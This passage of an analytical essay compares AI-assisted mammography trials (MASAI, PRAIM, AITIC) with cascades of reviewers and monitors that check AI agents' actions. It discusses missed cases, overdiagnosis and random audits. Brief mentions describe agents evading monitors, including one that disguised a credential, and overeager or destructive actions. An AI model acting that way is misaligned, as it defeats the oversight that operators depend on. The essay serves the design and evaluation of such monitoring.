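Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those using standard reading, but only 11 fewer cancers surfaced in the following two years. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have surfaced in that time under standard reading. Some would have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused any illness. Finding and treating such cancers, called overdiagnosis, harms the patient without preventing any illness.

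The sensitivity figures can't separate the two because they count every detected cancer as a success. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the extra detections, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

The types of cancer give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ (not yet grown into the surrounding tissue), and about half of these were high-grade, the type most likely to become invasive. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the pattern of detected cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis.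 However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were the lowest grade, and radiologists found about as many large tumours at screening with AI as without it (44 and 48). If early detection is helping, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at the next screening round.

### PRAIM: a prompt after the reader has decided

Germany's PRAIM study was larger but didn't assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual, and each could choose whether to use AI-supported software.

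The AI tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" that stayed hidden while the radiologist read the image. If the radiologist judged the image unsuspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the area that triggered it and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The safety net is a version of having reviewers judge first and see the monitor's output afterwards, except that they see the output only when it conflicts with their judgment.

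Radiologists saw 2,233 of these prompts and changed their minds after 1,077. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 cases where radiologists rejected the prompt.

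The voluntary design caused a serious problem by giving the AI group too many easy cases. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing their software, and some used the AI software for the tagged images and then switched to their usual program for the rest. They did this partly because the AI software at first couldn't zoom in on all four views together.

In the unweighted data, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other, a difference of 8%. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data so that the groups had similar mixes of radiologists and AI tags. This gave rates of 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with nearly equal recall rates. More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the weighting, which assumes that nothing else about an image affected both the choice of software and the chance of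 finding cancer. The researchers tested the method on a comparison that should have shown no effect. The estimate was 0.8%, but its range of −9.9% to 11.6% does not rule out a sizeable bias.

Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM than in MASAI because in situ cancers made up about 60% of the extra cancers in PRAIM (0.6 of 1.0 per 1,000 women), compared with 30% in MASAI. PRAIM's increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Data on interval cancers will help show how many of the extra detections mattered, but they take two to three years to collect and aren't in the published results.

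### When nobody reads the low scores

In both studies, a person looked at every mammogram. A person will also look at every mammogram in a British trial that is testing AI in place of the second reader, with 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). AITIC, a study in Córdoba, Spain, is the closest match to a cascade in which people see only flagged cases. Transpara alone cleared the mammograms it scored as low risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the others.

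Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Compared with standard double reading, the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%, but raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. The extra cancers must have been found in the third of mammograms that people still read, because no cancers are detected from mammograms left unread.

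Radiologists also read every mammogram in the standard way, so the researchers could see some of the mammograms the AI had wrongly cleared. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. (These counts don't quite fit the detection rates, which imply a difference of about 31 cancers, not 43.) In ten of the 11 cases, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer, so these cancers were probably hard to see. A hospital that adopted the strategy would stop the parallel reading and no longer learn about such cases at screening. Transpara doesn't yet have US clearance or European certification for this use.

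Detection doesn't always rise when AI clears cases. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a 2023 study, led by Dahlblom, in which AI decided which images people would read. Detection fell from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate fell from 3.60% to 2.81%.

MASAI's records show where the losses would be. The table covers the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

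| AI score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Leaving mammograms that scored 1 to 7 unread would have saved about two-thirds of the readings and missed 6 of the 244 cancers. Reading only the mammograms that scored 10 would have found 208, slightly more than the 203 that double reading found in a standard group of the same size. Judged only by cancers found at screening, a cascade that sent people 7% of the images would therefore have matched two radiologists who read everything.

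*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* gives similar figures for 99,489 examinations in Norway. Leaving examinations with AI scores of 1 to 5 unread would have cut the reading by 55% and missed 2.2% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Also leaving those with scores of 6 and 7 unread would have raised these figures to 71% and 3.1%.

These percentages count only cancers that human readers found, so they measure how much a programme would lose by giving up human reading, not how many cancers the AI scores as low risk. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a score of 10 captured 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that Transpara 1.7 had an AUC of 0.949 for cancers found at screening alone and 0.908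 with 200 interval cancers added. Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions likewise left out any that nobody had noticed.

Human reading may also be a weaker check when the reader knows that the AI has cleared the case. In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal (13 per 100,000), compared with 25 among 107,164 in the other group (23 per 100,000). Readers in the AI group typically spent 16 seconds on an image tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. Less careful reading may explain the gap in detection, but so could the radiologists' choice of software, or chance, since there were only 45 cancers.

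Giving some cleared cases a different test is another way to find what the first test missed. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which AI selected women with negative mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". An agent operator could similarly check risky-looking cleared sessions against network records.

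### What carries over to AI agents

MASAI is good evidence for giving more reviewers to higher-scoring cases. It provides much less evidence about leaving low-scoring cases unread, because one reader still read each of them. World A couldn't do the same, because reading a million actions a week at five minutes each would take more than 2,000 full-time reviewers.

Operators of AI agents can copy AITIC's method by running the random audits described earlier, though the harm they are looking for is even rarer. Radiologists in MASAI found about one cancer per 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, while World A has about one harmful action per 50,000 unflagged actions. AITIC's 11 missed cancers don't predict how many harmful actions a monitor will clear, because that depends on the monitor and on how the harm looks in the logs.

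Screening programmes can also check their results much more reliably. A biopsy settles most suspicious cases, and a cancer registry records diagnoses whether or not screening caught them. Agent operators have no such registry, and they may never trace the damage from a copied password back to the agent. A low number of late reports is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent monitor works than a low interval-cancer rate is for a screening programme.

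Operators can find out about misses sooner than a screening programme can, if they pay for the reviews. They can reread any stored transcript or plant a test case, whereas a doctor can't easily justify biopsies on thousands of women with clear mammograms.

An operator of an agent-monitoring cascade could also use random assignment, by assigning sessions at random to two versions of the cascade and comparing the harm that gets through. This would avoid a weakness in PRAIM, where radiologists chose which cases to read with AI. The comparison between Claude Code's auto mode and manual approval has the same weakness. MASAI's comparison was based on 175 interval cancers. World A's cascade misses 28 harmful actions a week, so about six weeks of traffic would contain as many misses. But if only one in ten were ever discovered, the trial would need more than a year to find that many, and the company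 would probably have replaced both the agent and the monitor by then.

Replacement matters more for agents because they may change in response to monitoring. Giving one tumour a Transpara score of 10 doesn't make later tumours harder to see. But if a developer trains its next agent only on transcripts that the monitor cleared, the training may favour harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, even if nobody intends this. An agent can also evade a check during a single task, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it disguised a credential. Agent operators therefore can't count on low scores staying fairly safe, whereas a screening programme can as long as its equipment and patients stay much the same.

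Harm is also much rarer among agent actions than cancer is among women at screening. In MASAI's AI group, about 8 in 1,000 women had a cancer that screening found or that surfaced later, which is about 80 times the rate of harmful actions in World A. Radiologists found cancer in 28% of the 490 women with the highest scores, while only 1.6% of World A's flags are true. Radiologists in the AI group dismissed many strong flags and still found more cancers than those in the standard group, but reviewers who almost never see a true flag may not do as well.

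Overdiagnosis has a close parallel in agent monitoring. A new monitor might double the number of flags that reviewers uphold by flagging every small edit outside the user's request, while still missing serious thefts. MASAI's researchers checked for overdiagnosis by reporting the size, grade and spread of the cancers. An operator could similarly grade the severity of the actions a monitor catches and those it misses.

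A missed cancer usually leaves more time for correction than a missed action by an AI agent. A woman with a missed tumour will normally have another mammogram within two years, and although interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis, some are still treatable. The time available varies more with agents. A review the next day is too late if an agent has copied a password, but a bad edit under version control is easier to fix than any missed cancer.

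The harm from a single miss also varies more in agent monitoring than in breast screening. Each interval cancer harms one patient, so it makes sense for a screening trial to set a margin on the number of misses. A missed agent action might delete a temporary file or destroy a company's production database. An operator could therefore keep its misses within 20% of the old number and still suffer many times the damage.
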